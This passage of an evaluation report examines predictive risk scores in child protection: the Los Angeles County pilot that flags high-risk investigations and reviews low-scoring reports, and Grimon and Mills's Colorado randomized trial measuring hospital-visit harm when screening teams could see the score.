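The comparison between supervisors with and without flagged investigations has a different problem because their ratings may reflect more than the flag itself. Supervisors at the office that adopted a protocol said they had a lot of support from administrators, and supervisors with helpful managers may feel better about almost any new project. Those with no flagged investigations had little to judge and had to learn unfamiliar software for no obvious benefit. A lukewarm rating from them may only mean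 that the pilot had barely affected their work. Supervisors who had never opened the report that carried the flag gave 17% of the responses.

The surveys do support the more modest conclusion that the supervisors who used the flag most did not generally resent it. That matters for adoption, but supervisors can like a tool without it changing how they think. A better test would randomly assign supervisors to read the same case file with or without a flag, then compare the questions they asked and the steps they proposed. With enough supervisors, this would separate the flag's effect on their thinking from the effects of their office and caseload.

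### Why the county dropped "complex risk"

At launch, supervisors saw the label "complex risk". An advisory group on racial disparities, which met in the pilot's first month, asked for a term that reflected less badly on families. Staff objected because they already used a checklist that gives families a risk level, so a family could be "moderate risk" on the checklist and "complex risk" on the list of open investigations. DCFS changed the label to "Enhanced Support", although CSDA, the Auckland research centre that helped build the model, still refers to "complex-risk protocols" on its web page about the pilot.

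The wording matters more because DCFS allows staff to share the label outside the department, with service providers and members of the family's support team, when this would help the family get suitable services. "Complex risk" conveys an unfavourable opinion of the parents to a therapist who reads it, while "Enhanced Support" describes what the department intends to do.

The new label, "Enhanced Support", doesn't show supervisors what the model predicted, and new staff could take it to mean that the family has asked for help or is already receiving it. Nobody tested whether supervisors responded differently to the two labels. The label changed early enough that nearly all the later results concern the new one.

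### Removals and new reports in the first 11 months

DCFS ran the model on investigations throughout the county but showed the results only to staff in the pilot offices, so researchers could compare flagged families there with flagged families elsewhere whose flags staff did not see. This is much better than comparing families who received extra attention with those who didn't, because the same model selected both groups without input from staff.

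| Outcome | Pilot offices | Other offices | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged: agency confirmed maltreatment | 30.1% | 31.3% | 0.38 |
| Flagged, with no open case: agency opened one | 29.0% | 30.1% | 0.55 |
| Flagged: child entered foster care after the investigation | 21.0% | 23.3% | 0.08 |
| Flagged: new report | 17.7% | 22.2% | 0.004 |
| Not flagged: new report | 10.4% | 10.1% | 0.31 |

The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance were at work. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant if *p* is below 0.05.

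DCFS was checking mainly for unintended harm, and the results are reassuring. Removals did not rise in the pilot offices, which suggests that staff did not treat the flag as a reason to take children away. In flagged investigations, staff in the pilot offices opened new cases more often for white children (49% against 35%) and less often for Hispanic children (28% against 34%). These were two statistically significant results out of 12 comparisons, and they could easily be due to chance.

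Flagged families in the pilot offices were also less likely than those elsewhere to be the subject of a new report, while unflagged families were about as likely. This makes it harder to argue that callers in those areas simply report less. It is also some evidence that unflagged families were not harmed by losing their supervisors' attention, though a new report is a crude measure of harm.

The result is probably less certain than the *p*-value of 0.004 implies. DCFS counted each child separately in its tests of removals. If it did the same for new reports, it treated siblings as independent cases, even though one phone call often covers them all. Flagged investigations in the first three months involved 2.7 children on average. In the extreme case where siblings always have the same outcome, the test statistic would fall from 8.2 to about 3.1 and *p* would rise to about 0.08.

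DCFS says that new reports were lower in all three pilot offices, which include the one where staff had noticed no change in their practice. Practice in that office may have changed after Mathematica's monitoring ended, or the history summaries may have helped without anyone holding more meetings. But the three offices may also have differed from the rest of the county for reasons unrelated to the flag.

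GCN (2022), an outlet covering government technology, reported in September 2022 that the department believed the pilot had also reduced missed assessments and errors in investigations. Such a reduction would be the most direct evidence that supervision had improved, but the department's review of the first 11 months includes no count of these errors. It relies instead on new reports and staff comments.

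### The 23% fall in deaths and near-deaths

The most important result came later, when *New Analysis of DCFS Data Shows Improvement in Safety* (Los Angeles County DCFS, 2024) reported significant improvements in child safety, based on data from August 2021 to December 2023. The department did the analysis with the Children's Data Network, the university research group that led the model's development. It also reported no increase in racial disparities and no race-based increase in foster care placements.

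*Methodology Addendum* (Putnam-Hornstein, Vaithianathan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of deaths and near-deaths in the months after flagged investigations in the pilot offices was 23% lower than after equally high-risk investigations in other offices. It describes the difference as statistically significant but gives neither a confidence interval nor the number of children who died or nearly died.

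Without those numbers, the percentage is hard to interpret. If 20 in every 1,000 flagged children would otherwise die or nearly die, a 23% reduction means between four and five fewer such cases. If only five would, it means about one fewer.

We can estimate how many deaths and near-deaths would be needed for a 23% reduction to be statistically significant. Let *a* be the number in the pilot offices and *b* the number elsewhere. In a simple comparison of two rates, the standard error of the logarithm of their ratio is about √(1/*a* + 1/*b*). A 23% reduction means a ratio of 0.77, whose logarithm is −0.26. To be significant at the usual 5% level, the logarithm has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the standard error can't exceed 0.133.

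The pilot offices had about 19% of the county's flagged children in the first 11 months. If that share held, a statistically significant result would require at least 66 deaths and near-deaths in the pilot offices and about 370 elsewhere. A barely significant result would be compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from almost zero to about 41%.

More than 430 cases is surprisingly many. If the model kept flagging children at the first-year rate, that would be about 24 cases for every 1,000 flagged children. The developers' earlier check of the model found only 19 child homicides over five years. Near-deaths may be far more common than homicides, and the evaluation may have used a different method from the simple one assumed here. It may also have counted the same injury more than once when a child had several flagged investigations, which would make the result look more certain than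 it is. Publishing the counts would resolve these uncertainties.

DCFS's deputy directors also each chose one office in their region, rather than selecting offices at random, and considered how ready it was and what other projects were under way. An office that is ready for a new project may have better managers and be improving already. Any other change in the three offices between 2021 and 2023 could also have contributed to the 23%. Comparing death and near-death rates in the same offices before August 2021 would help rule this out, but the addendum does not make that comparison.

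The count of near-deaths also depends partly on the department's own records. California counties must notify the state when abuse or neglect causes a death or near-death, and DCFS records these cases in its own system. Staff have little discretion over whether a child has died, but somewhat more over whether neglect caused an injury. More contact with a family could lead them to recognise more such injuries, which would hide part of a real improvement, or to accept more innocent explanations, which would exaggerate it.

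### The flag or the added supervision

Preliminary figures in the 2026 addendum suggest that staff acted on the flag. On average, flagged investigations in the pilot offices involved more services, including staff contacts and conversations with other people who knew the family, than similar investigations elsewhere. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues also found signs that new reports fell among flagged children who stayed at home.

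This fits the department's account, in which a flag leads to closer supervision, more contact and then greater safety. But it doesn't show how much each part of the pilot contributed, because supervisors in the pilot offices received the flag, the history summary, the training and their managers' interest all at once. The history summary probably wasn't enough by itself, since it also covered unflagged investigations and new reports didn't fall among those families. It may still have been most useful for families with long histories.

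The model may also matter less than the supervision. If early consultation protects any child in a troubled family, an agency might do nearly as well by choosing investigations with a simple rule, such as a previous foster care placement and a child under five. An agency could test this by giving the same extra supervision to investigations that the model picked and to others that a simple rule picked, then comparing the results. It could also show the flag to some supervisors without requiring anything further, to measure the effect of the flag alone.

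Rapid Safety Feedback did not reduce severe maltreatment in its statewide evaluation, which is another reason for caution. Los Angeles might have had a better result because it used the family's usual supervisor. Even so, a 23% cut in deaths and near-deaths would be remarkably large for optional practices that one office barely noticed in the early months. The result is encouraging evidence for the whole package, but the true effect could well be much smaller.

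### Expansion to the rest of the county

Based on these results, DCFS announced in September 2024 that it would adopt the tool permanently and add three offices later that year. Hawthorne, Metro North and Vermont Corridor did not start until June 2025. Seven more offices followed in February 2026 and five in April. DCFS added the last one, West Los Angeles, in June 2026 and planned for it to start in late summer, which would bring the total to 19.

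If the early pilot's rate of 7.7% applied to the county's roughly 30,000 investigations a year, supervisors would handle about 2,300 flagged investigations. The managers who attended six meetings in two weeks worked in offices that DCFS had chosen partly for their readiness. Offices with more vacancies or less experienced supervisors may find that routine harder to keep up.

The expansion also removes the comparison that made the pilot informative, because every office will soon use the flag. Researchers could still learn from the staggered start dates by checking whether deaths, near-deaths and new reports fell in each group of offices when it began using the flag, and not before. The three offices that joined in June 2025 started about eight months before the next group, which is a short time for counting deaths but probably long enough to see whether supervisors consulted earlier.

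The age rule allows another comparison, which will still be possible after the expansion. A high-risk investigation gets a flag if the youngest child is ten but not if the youngest is eleven, and those families should otherwise be much alike. Comparing them could show whether a flag changes how supervisors treat a family, but it could reveal little about deaths because severe harm is rarer at these ages.

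## Using a low score to give a report a second look

The Los Angeles model scores every investigation the county opens, but for four years supervisors saw only a flag on the highest-scoring tenth. In July 2025 three other offices, Palmdale, Santa Clarita and Torrance, began using low scores too. When an investigation there scores in the lower half and meets several further conditions, staff consider whether it is needed, a process called Enhanced Referral Review. Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues describe it in their July 2026 addendum.

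In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, teams saw the score before they decided, and investigations of low-risk families fell. In Los Angeles, the hotline has already accepted the report when the review begins. Hotline calls average 15 minutes and a supervisor approves each decision, according to the Los Angeles County DCFS fact sheet *Los Angeles County Child Protection Hotline* (2024). The regional office therefore has to consider reversing a decision that two colleagues have already made.

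Regional offices could close accepted reports without a visit before the model existed. Los Angeles County DCFS calls this "evaluating out". Its policy guide lets an assistant regional administrator do it if an investigation has already covered the same incident, if staff learn enough by telephone, or if the hotline should not have accepted the report. Santa Clarita was already evaluating out some reports, and its staff said the flag mainly made candidates easier to find.

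The review brings the model closer to a decision than the county first intended. California's social services department had advised against using a predictive model at any specific decision point, so Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues originally placed theirs between decisions. The low-score flag does not close a report by itself, but its purpose is to make staff reconsider a screening decision.

### From 2,005 investigations to 378

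The addendum counts the investigations that met each condition between 14 July and 14 December 2025:

| | Palmdale | Santa Clarita | Torrance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All investigations | 524 | 542 | 939 | 2,005 |
| Score in the lower half (1 to 5) | 270 | 349 | 548 | 1,167 |
| Lower half, with a five-day response time | 211 | 265 | 434 | 910 |
| Flagged for review | 78 | 134 | 166 | 378 |

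The first condition is a score in the lower half of the model's range. When the county chose this cut-off for an earlier project, fewer than 5% of the children below it entered foster care within two years. However, staff had investigated all of those families, and some children may have stayed at home because a caseworker visited and arranged help. A low score therefore means that placement is unlikely after an investigation, but it doesn't show that the family can safely go without one.

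The second condition is that the hotline gave the caseworker five days to respond. This excluded 257 investigations, or 22% of those with low scores. Among all the county's investigations in 2021–22, one in five needed an immediate response. The two shares come from different offices and years, but their similarity suggests that a low score is a poor guide to urgency.

The other conditions removed 532 more investigations, and the addendum doesn't give separate figures for each. Under these conditions, no child can have a current allegation of severe neglect, physical abuse, sexual abuse or caretaker incapacity, meaning a parent is unable to provide care. No child can already be in care or have an open investigation or case. The family must have no confirmed maltreatment on record, no adult who has lost parental rights, and no more than three earlier reports with inconclusive allegations.

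The criteria also exclude anyone who may have a history in another California county, because the model uses only Los Angeles records. The statewide case system gives each person an identification number. If that number is older than the person's first report in Los Angeles, another county probably created it. Without this check, a family could score low simply because it had moved.

These rules partly overlap with information already in the model, but the developers wanted a group with very low rates of death and near-death, and criteria that the county could defend in public. An administrator can explain "no confirmed maltreatment" much more easily than a score of 4.

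The county expanded the criteria in April 2026 after hearing from the offices. One change excludes reports with a five-day response time if the hotline gave an instruction to visit by an earlier date. The 378 flags came from the original July 2025 criteria, so this change alone would have reduced the number.

### When the caller's account overrules the score

Staff at all three offices found flags on neglect reports whose narratives plainly showed the need for an investigation. The families in these reports typically had little recorded history. A family can score low because it is safe or because nobody has reported it before.

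For example, a caller might describe a toddler who keeps wandering onto a busy road while a parent sleeps. If the hotline recorded this as general neglect with a five-day response, and the family had no history, the report could meet every condition even though a person reading the account would see the danger at once.

Staff in all three offices read the narrative before they decide whether to discuss a report, and any report they reject goes on to an ordinary investigation. So when the narrative is alarming, a misleading low score only adds some reading time.

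A vague account is more dangerous. If the caller knew little and the family is new to the agency, the narrative may sound mild and the score will probably be low. Staff could take these as two separate reassurances when both result from a lack of information. Telephone calls can help. Santa Clarita and Torrance contact people who know the family, including the person who made the report, and Santa Clarita sometimes contacts the parents. The county's policy advises staff to consider how long a professional has known the family and how good that contact has been.

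### Weekly meetings and quick consultations

The county let each office design its own review. Palmdale and Santa Clarita hold a meeting every Tuesday, while Torrance holds a consultation whenever a suitable report comes in.

| | Palmdale | Santa Clarita | Torrance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | One hour | One hour | 10 to 30 minutes |
| Who reads the report first | Administrators and two supervisors | Administrators | The assigned supervisor and caseworker |
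| Who attends | A facilitator, an administrator, two supervisors and a caseworker | Up to nine regional staff, plus a hotline administrator and mental health staff | The supervisor, the caseworker and an administrator |
| Who arranges help for a family whose report is closed | A community liaison at the meeting | Staff, through agencies they know | Staff, through agencies they know |

All three offices check the narrative, the family's child protection history and criminal records. At the Tuesday meetings, participants also check four other databases and follow a worksheet covering worries about the child, the family's strengths and any grey areas. Santa Clarita rates the situation from 1 to 10. In every office, those present decide by consensus whether to investigate, close the report, or close it and refer the family for help.

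The Tuesday meetings bring in more points of view but take more staff time. When everyone attends, each hour of meeting in Santa Clarita uses at least 11 hours of staff time, compared with an hour and a half for the longest consultation in Torrance. The meetings also cover only reports that arrive between Friday and Monday, so a family reported on a Wednesday may go through an investigation that the same office would have cancelled if the call had come on a Friday.

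Torrance can consider reports all week, but fewer people take part. The caseworker who presents a report there would also have to investigate it if it stays open, so closing it saves them weeks of work. The supervisor and administrator are the main safeguard against closing a report for that reason. At the Tuesday meetings, a caseworker from a rotating group prepares the review, and the assigned caseworker takes over if the investigation continues.

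In interviews in October 2025, about three months after the launch, staff in Palmdale and Torrance said that sharing the decision led to better conversations and made the decision feel safer. They also said that a caseworker who goes on to investigate starts with more information. These comments are good evidence that staff found the process useful, but not that staff closed the right reports.

### Late alerts, unused screens and work credit

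The email about a low-scoring report goes out the day after the report arrives. By then a caseworker may already have visited the family, even if they had five days to respond. In Palmdale and Santa Clarita, the staff who assign investigations now guess from the allegations which reports the model will flag, then check their guesses against the emails later.

The delay is worse in Torrance, where staff work four ten-hour days a week and a review can be delayed until the fourth or fifth day. Administrators there try to reach the caseworker as soon as an alert arrives. In the other two offices, the reviewing caseworker typically has one day to gather information before the Tuesday meeting, which limits how many reports the office can consider.

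State law allows up to ten days for less urgent reports, according to California State Auditor's *Audit Results*, and the county set the five-day limit itself. The county could therefore give reviewers longer, but this could further delay visits to the families who turn out to need one. The auditor found that staff had met the required time frames in only 19 of 30 reports it examined from 2013 to 2018.

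One screen in the software lists flagged reports and another gives details. Palmdale doesn't use the list because an administrator has to select each supervisor separately to see it. None of the offices uses the details screen, since caseworkers have no access to it and supervisors prefer to confirm details in the main case system. Palmdale also stopped inviting community organisations to its meetings because there were few meetings, they were often cancelled, and the organisations felt underused.

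Work credit is a harder problem. A caseworker may spend hours gathering information for a review, then go straight back into the rotation for new investigations if the office closes the report. Palmdale and Santa Clarita give no credit for this work, which discourages people from doing it. Torrance gives credit when a report is closed, which could encourage caseworkers to recommend closing too many. Its supervisors try to prevent this by forwarding only the reports they think qualify.

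### Forty low-scoring reports on Black children

The county had already examined low-scoring investigations as part of its Racial Equity Feedback Loop, a project to find out whether callers and hotline staff were exposing Black families to needless investigations. The department's quality improvement staff reviewed 40 closed investigations involving 81 children. Each investigation had a low score, involved at least one Black child and included no allegation of physical or sexual abuse. In each, the caseworker had not confirmed any maltreatment and the department had not opened a case for services.

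According to Los Angeles County DCFS, the reviewers asked whether the hotline had needed to accept each of these reports. They had recordings of the calls as well as the written records. They concluded that the hotline had acted appropriately because many of the families needed follow-up and services to keep the children safe, even though these should have been among the easiest investigations to call unnecessary. Many reports involved domestic violence, and the police had made more of them than any other group.

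This is a strong reason not to treat a low score as proof that an investigation was unnecessary. The new review is harder in one respect, because staff must decide before anyone has investigated, while the earlier reviewers knew that the caseworker had confirmed nothing. Some of the 378 flagged reports may concern maltreatment that an investigation would confirm.

But the 40 cases don't prove that every family needed an investigation either. The reviewers worked for the department whose decisions they were judging, and a family can need help without needing an investigation. The reviewers also stressed services, which is odd because the department had opened no case for any of these families. They recommended exploring whether community organisations could respond to some reports like these instead, and working more closely with the police on domestic violence.

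The hotline uses little discretion with domestic violence. In 2020 it accepted 96.3% of reports that mentioned it and 72.3% of the others (Los Angeles County Department of Public Health, 2023). The department usually records these reports as emotional abuse, which does not rule out Enhanced Referral Review. Staff may therefore have to decide whether to close the kind of report that the earlier reviewers thought the hotline was right to accept.

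The new review covers families of every race, but it may help Black families less than others, because Black children are more likely to have high scores and the rules on past history could exclude more of their families. The addendum gives no racial breakdown of the 378 flags, so nobody outside the project can check this.

### The missing results

The addendum reports no outcomes for the children in Enhanced Referral Review, nor does it state how many of the 378 flagged reports staff discussed or closed. Its four authors include the model's developers and members of the team that introduced it. The interviews support their conclusion that frontline staff have been willing to use an algorithm to revisit screening decisions. They also call such algorithms "a scalable tool for right-sizing the system", but that depends on whether the children are safe after staff close a report, on which the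 addendum has no evidence.

The team planned three months of monitoring from May 2026, with Santa Fe Springs as a fourth office. Administrators would record what happened to each flagged report and why, and the team would then look for new reports and later investigation outcomes. The county does not appear to have published any results by early December 2026.

Even good results would need careful interpretation, because staff close the reports that worry them least. Those families should do better than the ones staff investigate, whether or not closing the reports was wise. The groups will also be small. If staff closed 200 reports and investigated 200, and 10% of the investigated families had a new report, the rate among the closed ones would have to reach about 17% before the difference was statistically significant. Deaths and serious injuries would be far too rare to compare. A fairer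 test would follow every flagged family and compare them with families who meet the same criteria in offices that don't hold reviews.

The county plans to use the findings to decide whether to extend the review to more offices. At the rate in the first three offices, the county's 30,000 investigations a year would produce about 5,700 flags. Other agencies may try something similar before Los Angeles has those findings, since ACF (2026) named diverting low-risk families as one use of predictive models when it announced its pilot grants.

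## The Colorado trial of workers with and without a score

An agency learns whether a child was in danger mainly by investigating, so its records can't show whether staff were right to leave a family alone. Suppose staff investigate 300 of 1,000 reported children and confirm that 60 have suffered maltreatment. There could be 35 more victims or 105 among the 700 children they don't investigate, and the records would look the same. A risk score could help staff miss far fewer children, or lead them to miss more, without changing the agency's records.

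A later report to the hotline reveals some of these mistakes, but not every child is reported again. Grimon and Mills calculate that most Californian children with a first confirmed finding of maltreatment between 2014 and 2019 had already appeared in a report that staff did not investigate. Foster care placements are no better as a measure, because staff help decide them.

The Colorado trial dealt with this problem by combining random assignment with hospital records, which cover children whether or not the agency visits them.

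### How the trial worked

The trial ran from 1 November 2020 to 29 March 2022. The first time a household appeared, the software randomly assigned it to have its scores shown to the screening team or hidden. For households with hidden scores, the team opened the same screen, found no score and held its usual discussion. Children kept their assignment if someone reported them again, which happened often, so the trial compares having the score every time with never having it.

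Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not require them to or monitor whether they did. When a score was available, teams wrote it down in at least 73% of cases. The researchers had also planned to show some teams which features had raised or lowered a score. They dropped that part because the partner organisation found it unfeasible, according to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments. The trial therefore did not test whether an explanation would have helped.

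The 4,681 children are about two thirds of the 6,852 whom the software scored and assigned. Grimon and Mills left out 603 children because another member of their household was already in the trial, and 836 because their reports did not go to an ordinary screening team. The most urgent reports never received a score because the software took a night to transfer the records, so the results concern reports that could wait until the next morning.

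The county is one of Colorado's largest. Its median household income is about 15% above the national median, 92% of its residents are white, and its teams investigate a smaller share of reports than most agencies do.

For the outcome, Grimon and Mills obtained records of hospital stays and emergency room visits across the state up to June 2022. They started counting 30 days after the report, since an investigation can itself send a child to a doctor. They then combined six counts into a "harm index":

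- emergency, urgent and trauma visits
- visits for injuries
- emergency visits that routine care should have prevented, such as some for asthma
- exposure to drugs or other substances
- diagnoses of maltreatment
- deliberate injuries, including self-harm.

The index averages the six counts, each expressed in standard deviations, with zero set as the average for children without a visible score. It misses abuse or neglect that doesn't bring a child to hospital, and it includes ordinary accidents. Accidents should be about equally common in both groups, so including them makes a real effect harder to detect but doesn't create a false one.

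### Why a clearer view of risk should help

Grimon and Mills's model of a team's judgement, introduced earlier, gives a reason to expect some benefit even if teams don't follow the score. A team's best estimate of a child's risk is

E[*r* | *m*] = (1 − *γ*)*α* + *γm*

which blends the average risk *α* with the risk *m* that the team perceives. The less noise there is in *m*, the larger its weight *γ*.

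For example, if the average risk on an arbitrary scale is 10, and true risk and noise both have a variance of 16, *γ* is one half. A team perceives a child's risk as 18 and happens to be right. It can't know this, so it estimates the risk at 14. If a score halves the variance of the noise, *γ* rises to two thirds and the estimate rises to 15.3. The team then underestimates the risk by 2.7 instead of 4.

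Across all children, the average squared error is V(*r*)V(*ε*) / (V(*r*) + V(*ε*)), where V is the variance, *r* is the true risk and *ε* is the noise. In this example it falls from 8 to 5.3. The model assumes that harm to a child equals the square of the amount by which the team underestimates the risk, and is zero when the team overestimates it. Half the errors are underestimates, so the average harm falls from 4 to 2.7.

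In a group whose true risks vary twice as much, the average harm would fall by more, from 5.3 to 3.2. The model therefore predicts that a score helps most in groups that include both very safe children and children in great danger. It leaves out any harm that a needless investigation does to a child, although it counts the cost to the agency.

### Injuries and the harm index

Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer injury admissions (including emergency room visits), or 34 fewer per 1,000 children, than the 166 per 1,000 among children whose teams could not see it. Their harm index was 0.05 standard deviations lower. For comparison, among children whose teams could not see the score, the index was 0.34 standard deviations higher for those the agency removed from home than for the rest.

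The index result just meets the usual standard of statistical significance. The injury result falls just short of it, and the data are compatible with anything from about 71 fewer injury admissions per 1,000 children to three more.

These figures come from the paper's February 2026 revision. As recently as August 2025, Grimon and Mills reported a 29% fall in injury admissions, and that figure may still circulate.

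| | 2025 version | February 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|
| Children | 3,431 | 4,681 |
| Injury admissions per child without the score | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| Change with the score | −0.060 (29%) | −0.034 (21%) |
| *p* for injury admissions | Below 0.05 | 0.068 |
| Change in the harm index | −0.061 | −0.050 |
| *p* for the harm index | Below 0.05 | 0.046 |

The earlier version used only children from the first year of the trial. This was sensible because the hospital data covered only a few months for children who entered later, and the county began showing scores for every family as soon as the trial ended, which would shrink any difference between the groups. But the researchers had not planned to use this smaller sample, and results from a sample chosen afterwards are more likely to look good by chance. The revised figures are more reliable, though they may slightly understate the effect.

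The index has a similar weakness, because the researchers didn't specify how they would combine the different kinds of visit when they added their hospital analyses to the AEA RCT Registry. They added them in September 2022, after the trial had ended but before the hospital records arrived. Grimon and Mills tried several other methods, and most gave a similar fall, with *p*-values between about 0.045 and 0.10. When they measured whether a child had any visit of each kind, rather than how many, the fall was smaller and not statistically significant.

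That difference suggests that the benefit was concentrated among children with many serious visits. In the 2025 version, 1.6% of children without a visible score were in the worst 1% of the whole sample, compared with about 0.5% of children with one. That worst 1% is only 34 of the 3,431 children, with indexes between 2.6 and 29 standard deviations above average. If showing the score kept about 20 children out of this group, and they would otherwise have averaged about 5.5 standard deviations above average, their absence alone would explain the entire fall in the index. Preventing severe, repeated harm to 20 children would be a considerable achievement, but a result that depends on so few could change a good deal in a second trial.

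Grimon and Mills value those 20 cases at $5 million, using a low published estimate of what maltreatment costs over a victim's lifetime. This assumes that each of these children would otherwise have been maltreated. The tool cost $250,000 to develop and costs $15,000 a year to maintain, so the benefit would exceed the cost of development and two years of maintenance even if the assumption held for only two of the children.

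Parents might also have avoided hospitals for fear of another report. There is little reason to expect this, since the score did not change how many families the agency investigated. Total hospital visits were about the same in both groups, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate fall. Cancer visits, which a risk score can't affect, didn't differ either, but they were so rare that this check had almost no chance of detecting a problem.

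### A fault in the random assignment

Between November 2020 and March 2021, a coding mistake overwrote some families' assignments, so Grimon and Mills excluded 238 children from their analysis. The implementing partner's attempt to fix the mistake caused two more problems.

When children in the same family had conflicting assignments, the software now showed the score for all of them. This moved 80 children from the group without scores to the group with scores. The software also began assigning children with no recorded mother one at a time instead of as a family. For three such siblings, the chance that the score stayed hidden fell from one in two to one in eight, because all three had to be assigned to the group without scores. Large families therefore became more likely to be in the group with scores.

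Family size could affect hospital visits, so a simple comparison of the two groups would be misleading. But assignment was random among families of the same size, and Grimon and Mills adjust for family size. They also tested an extreme case in which none of the children who changed groups had any relevant hospital visits. The fall in the index shrank to 0.041 (*p* = 0.10). The fault probably didn't produce the main result, though it would take little to make that result statistically insignificant by the usual threshold.

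### The same number of investigations, but different families

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the score, and using it had no measurable effect on the number of removals or new reports. They also didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they had the score. By contrast, *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) found that a score used in Northampton County, Pennsylvania, increased placements and services for the children at highest risk.

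In the Colorado trial, teams that saw the score did not investigate more of the children who scored high, which is surprising at first because the score does predict harm. Grimon and Mills argue that these teams instead made better choices among children with similar scores, and they offer four tests of this.

The most direct test uses screened-out children, whom the teams decided not to investigate. Random assignment gave the two groups the same mix of children at the start, so if screened-out children later do better in the group with scores, the teams there probably left a safer set of families alone. These children's harm index was 0.074 lower in the group with scores, though the difference was not quite significant at the usual level. Some screened-out families were investigated after a later report, but the estimate was similar, if less precise, for children whom the agency never investigated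 during the trial.

The other tests concern which children the teams chose to investigate. Caseworkers found injuries on about 11% of the children they investigated when the team had seen the score, and on 6% when it had not. Caseworkers didn't normally know the score, so the difference probably arose from which families the teams chose, not from a more thorough search. Among children scoring 16 to 20, teams without the score tended to investigate those with fewer serious hospital visits in the previous six months. Teams with the score did not, even though they couldn't see medical records. They also chose children for whom a separate statistical model predicted more harm.

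All four tests use the 2025 version's smaller sample, and none is conclusive alone. But they rely on different information, including hospital records and a caseworker's findings, and they all favour the same explanation.

Grimon and Mills suggest that teams considered how much an investigation would help, as well as how likely harm was. An investigation might do more for a family with a score of 12 whose circumstances have just changed than for a family with a score of 19 that already receives every service the agency can offer. This is plausible, but the trial didn't measure how much teams thought an investigation would help.

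An earlier draft of the paper described a different pattern, in which teams with the score became less likely to investigate high-scoring families and more likely to investigate low-scoring ones. That pattern depended on 544 children whose reports had gone to an overflow meeting. The discussion notes confirmed that workers there never opened the tool, whichever group a family was in. Any difference between the two groups in that meeting must have come from chance, so Grimon and Mills were right to exclude those children.

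The pattern in the draft had a *p*-value of 0.098, close to the 0.068 for injury admissions in the current revision. That is a reason to wait for a second trial before relying on the injury figure.

### What teams wrote in their notes

The discussion notes give some idea of how a score could improve decisions without teams following it. Grimon and Mills counted words they expected the score to make more relevant. Words about family structure, such as "sibling" and "custody", appeared in the notes for 59% of children without a visible score and about 63% of those with one. Words about time, such as "prior", "new" and "immediate", appeared for 65% and about 69%. The difference for time is statistically significant, and the difference for family structure falls just short of significance.

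Grimon and Mills believe the score made a family's history easier to take in, which left teams freer to consider what had changed. For example, a note that a parent is "now sober" means more when the team has the earlier reports in mind.

The evidence for this explanation is weak. The researchers chose the word lists to fit their theory after broader searches for patterns had found nothing. The screen also lists a score for each child, so a worker who copies the scores into the notes might mention siblings more often without thinking about them any differently. The notes also don't show whether the number itself mattered, since opening any screen that reminded the team of the family's history might have had some of the same effect.

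### Larger benefits in difficult cases

If a score saves mental effort, it should help most when a case is hard to assess. Grimon and Mills tested this using three signs that a case is complex. The figures are from the 2025 version, and a negative number means less harm when workers had the score.

| Sign of complexity | Share of children | Change in harm index, complex cases | Change in harm index, other cases |
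|---|---|---|---|
| Notes express uncertainty, such as "unclear" or a question mark | 52% | −0.135 | +0.018 |
| Discussion lasts at least 15 minutes | 27% | −0.123 | −0.017 |
| Child had a relevant hospital visit in the previous 180 days | 16% | −0.367 | −0.005 |

On every measure, nearly all the benefit went to the complex cases. The three signs overlap very little, so the same few families can't account for the whole pattern.

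Two of the measures are flawed, however, because teams wrote their notes and held their discussions after the score was available, so seeing it could have changed which cases counted as complex. For example, a low score could reassure a team about a safe family, and a high one could make it unsure about another. The share of uncertain cases could then stay the same, as it did in the trial, while the families in that category changed, so the comparison would no longer be between similar children.

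Hospital visits before the report don't have this problem, because the score can't affect visits that have already happened. But a recent visit is as much a sign of poor health or danger as of complexity. When the score was hidden, children with a recent visit had a later harm index 0.65 standard deviations higher than other children, so there was far more harm to prevent. The pattern remained after Grimon and Mills adjusted for the risk score, but the score doesn't include medical history. It's safer to conclude that the benefit went mostly to children who were already coming to serious harm, whether or not their cases were hard to understand.

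### Results for Black children and other groups

When teams in the trial could not see the score, they investigated about 69% of Black children with scores in the lower half, compared with 27% of other low-scoring children. When they could see it, they investigated about 32% of these Black children and 30% of the others.

In the model, a team that overestimates the average risk among Black children also overestimates the risk to an individual Black child, because its estimate gives that average a weight of 1 − *γ*. The score could therefore narrow the gap by reducing this weight, which falls from one half to one third in the example above. From what workers told them, the researchers also thought a low score might give a team the confidence to close a report. But the gap almost vanished in the trial, and a modest change in the weight would not narrow it that much.

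This result rests on very small numbers. The trial included only 170 Black children, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. Siblings receive the same decision, so a different choice about one family with four children could change the rate in a group of 23 by 17 percentage points.

The size of the result also depends on the method. The researchers' preplanned analysis, which used the full score from 1 to 20, found a smaller reduction that was not statistically significant. The reduction was also smaller and not significant when they added information about race from hospital records. Across all scores, the gap between Black children and others fell from 20 percentage points to about seven, but chance could explain that change too. Low-scoring Black children didn't clearly suffer more harm when teams investigated fewer of them, though the trial was too small to rule out an increase.

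Grimon and Mills also compared harm between groups:

| Group | Children | Extra harm when the score was hidden | Change in that gap with the score | *p* for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 170 | 0.38 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| Hispanic | 816 | 0.18 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| Girls | 2,452 | 0.09 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Families receiving food assistance | 2,977 | 0.11 | −0.06 | 0.17 |

Every gap narrowed by more than half, as the model predicts for groups with more varied risks. None of the changes is statistically significant, and the figure for Black children is very uncertain. The results are some evidence against the fear that the score would widen these gaps, at least in a county where teams make the decision.

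### Would the score have done better alone?

To establish complementarity, Grimon and Mills also had to compare teams using the score with the score alone. State law prevented them from letting a score decide real cases, so they estimated what would have happened if it had. They ranked the children whose scores had been hidden by score, and compared a hypothetical rule of investigating the top 30% with what the teams had done.

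| | Team investigated | Team did not investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would investigate | Use the child's actual outcome | Reduce the child's actual harm by an assumed benefit |
| Rule would not investigate | Assume the child would have been no worse off | Use the child's actual outcome |

The assumption in the bottom left favours the rule, because some of those children presumably did benefit from the investigation and would have lost that benefit under the rule. The estimate is therefore a best case for the score, and by construction it can't be worse than the result for teams without the score.

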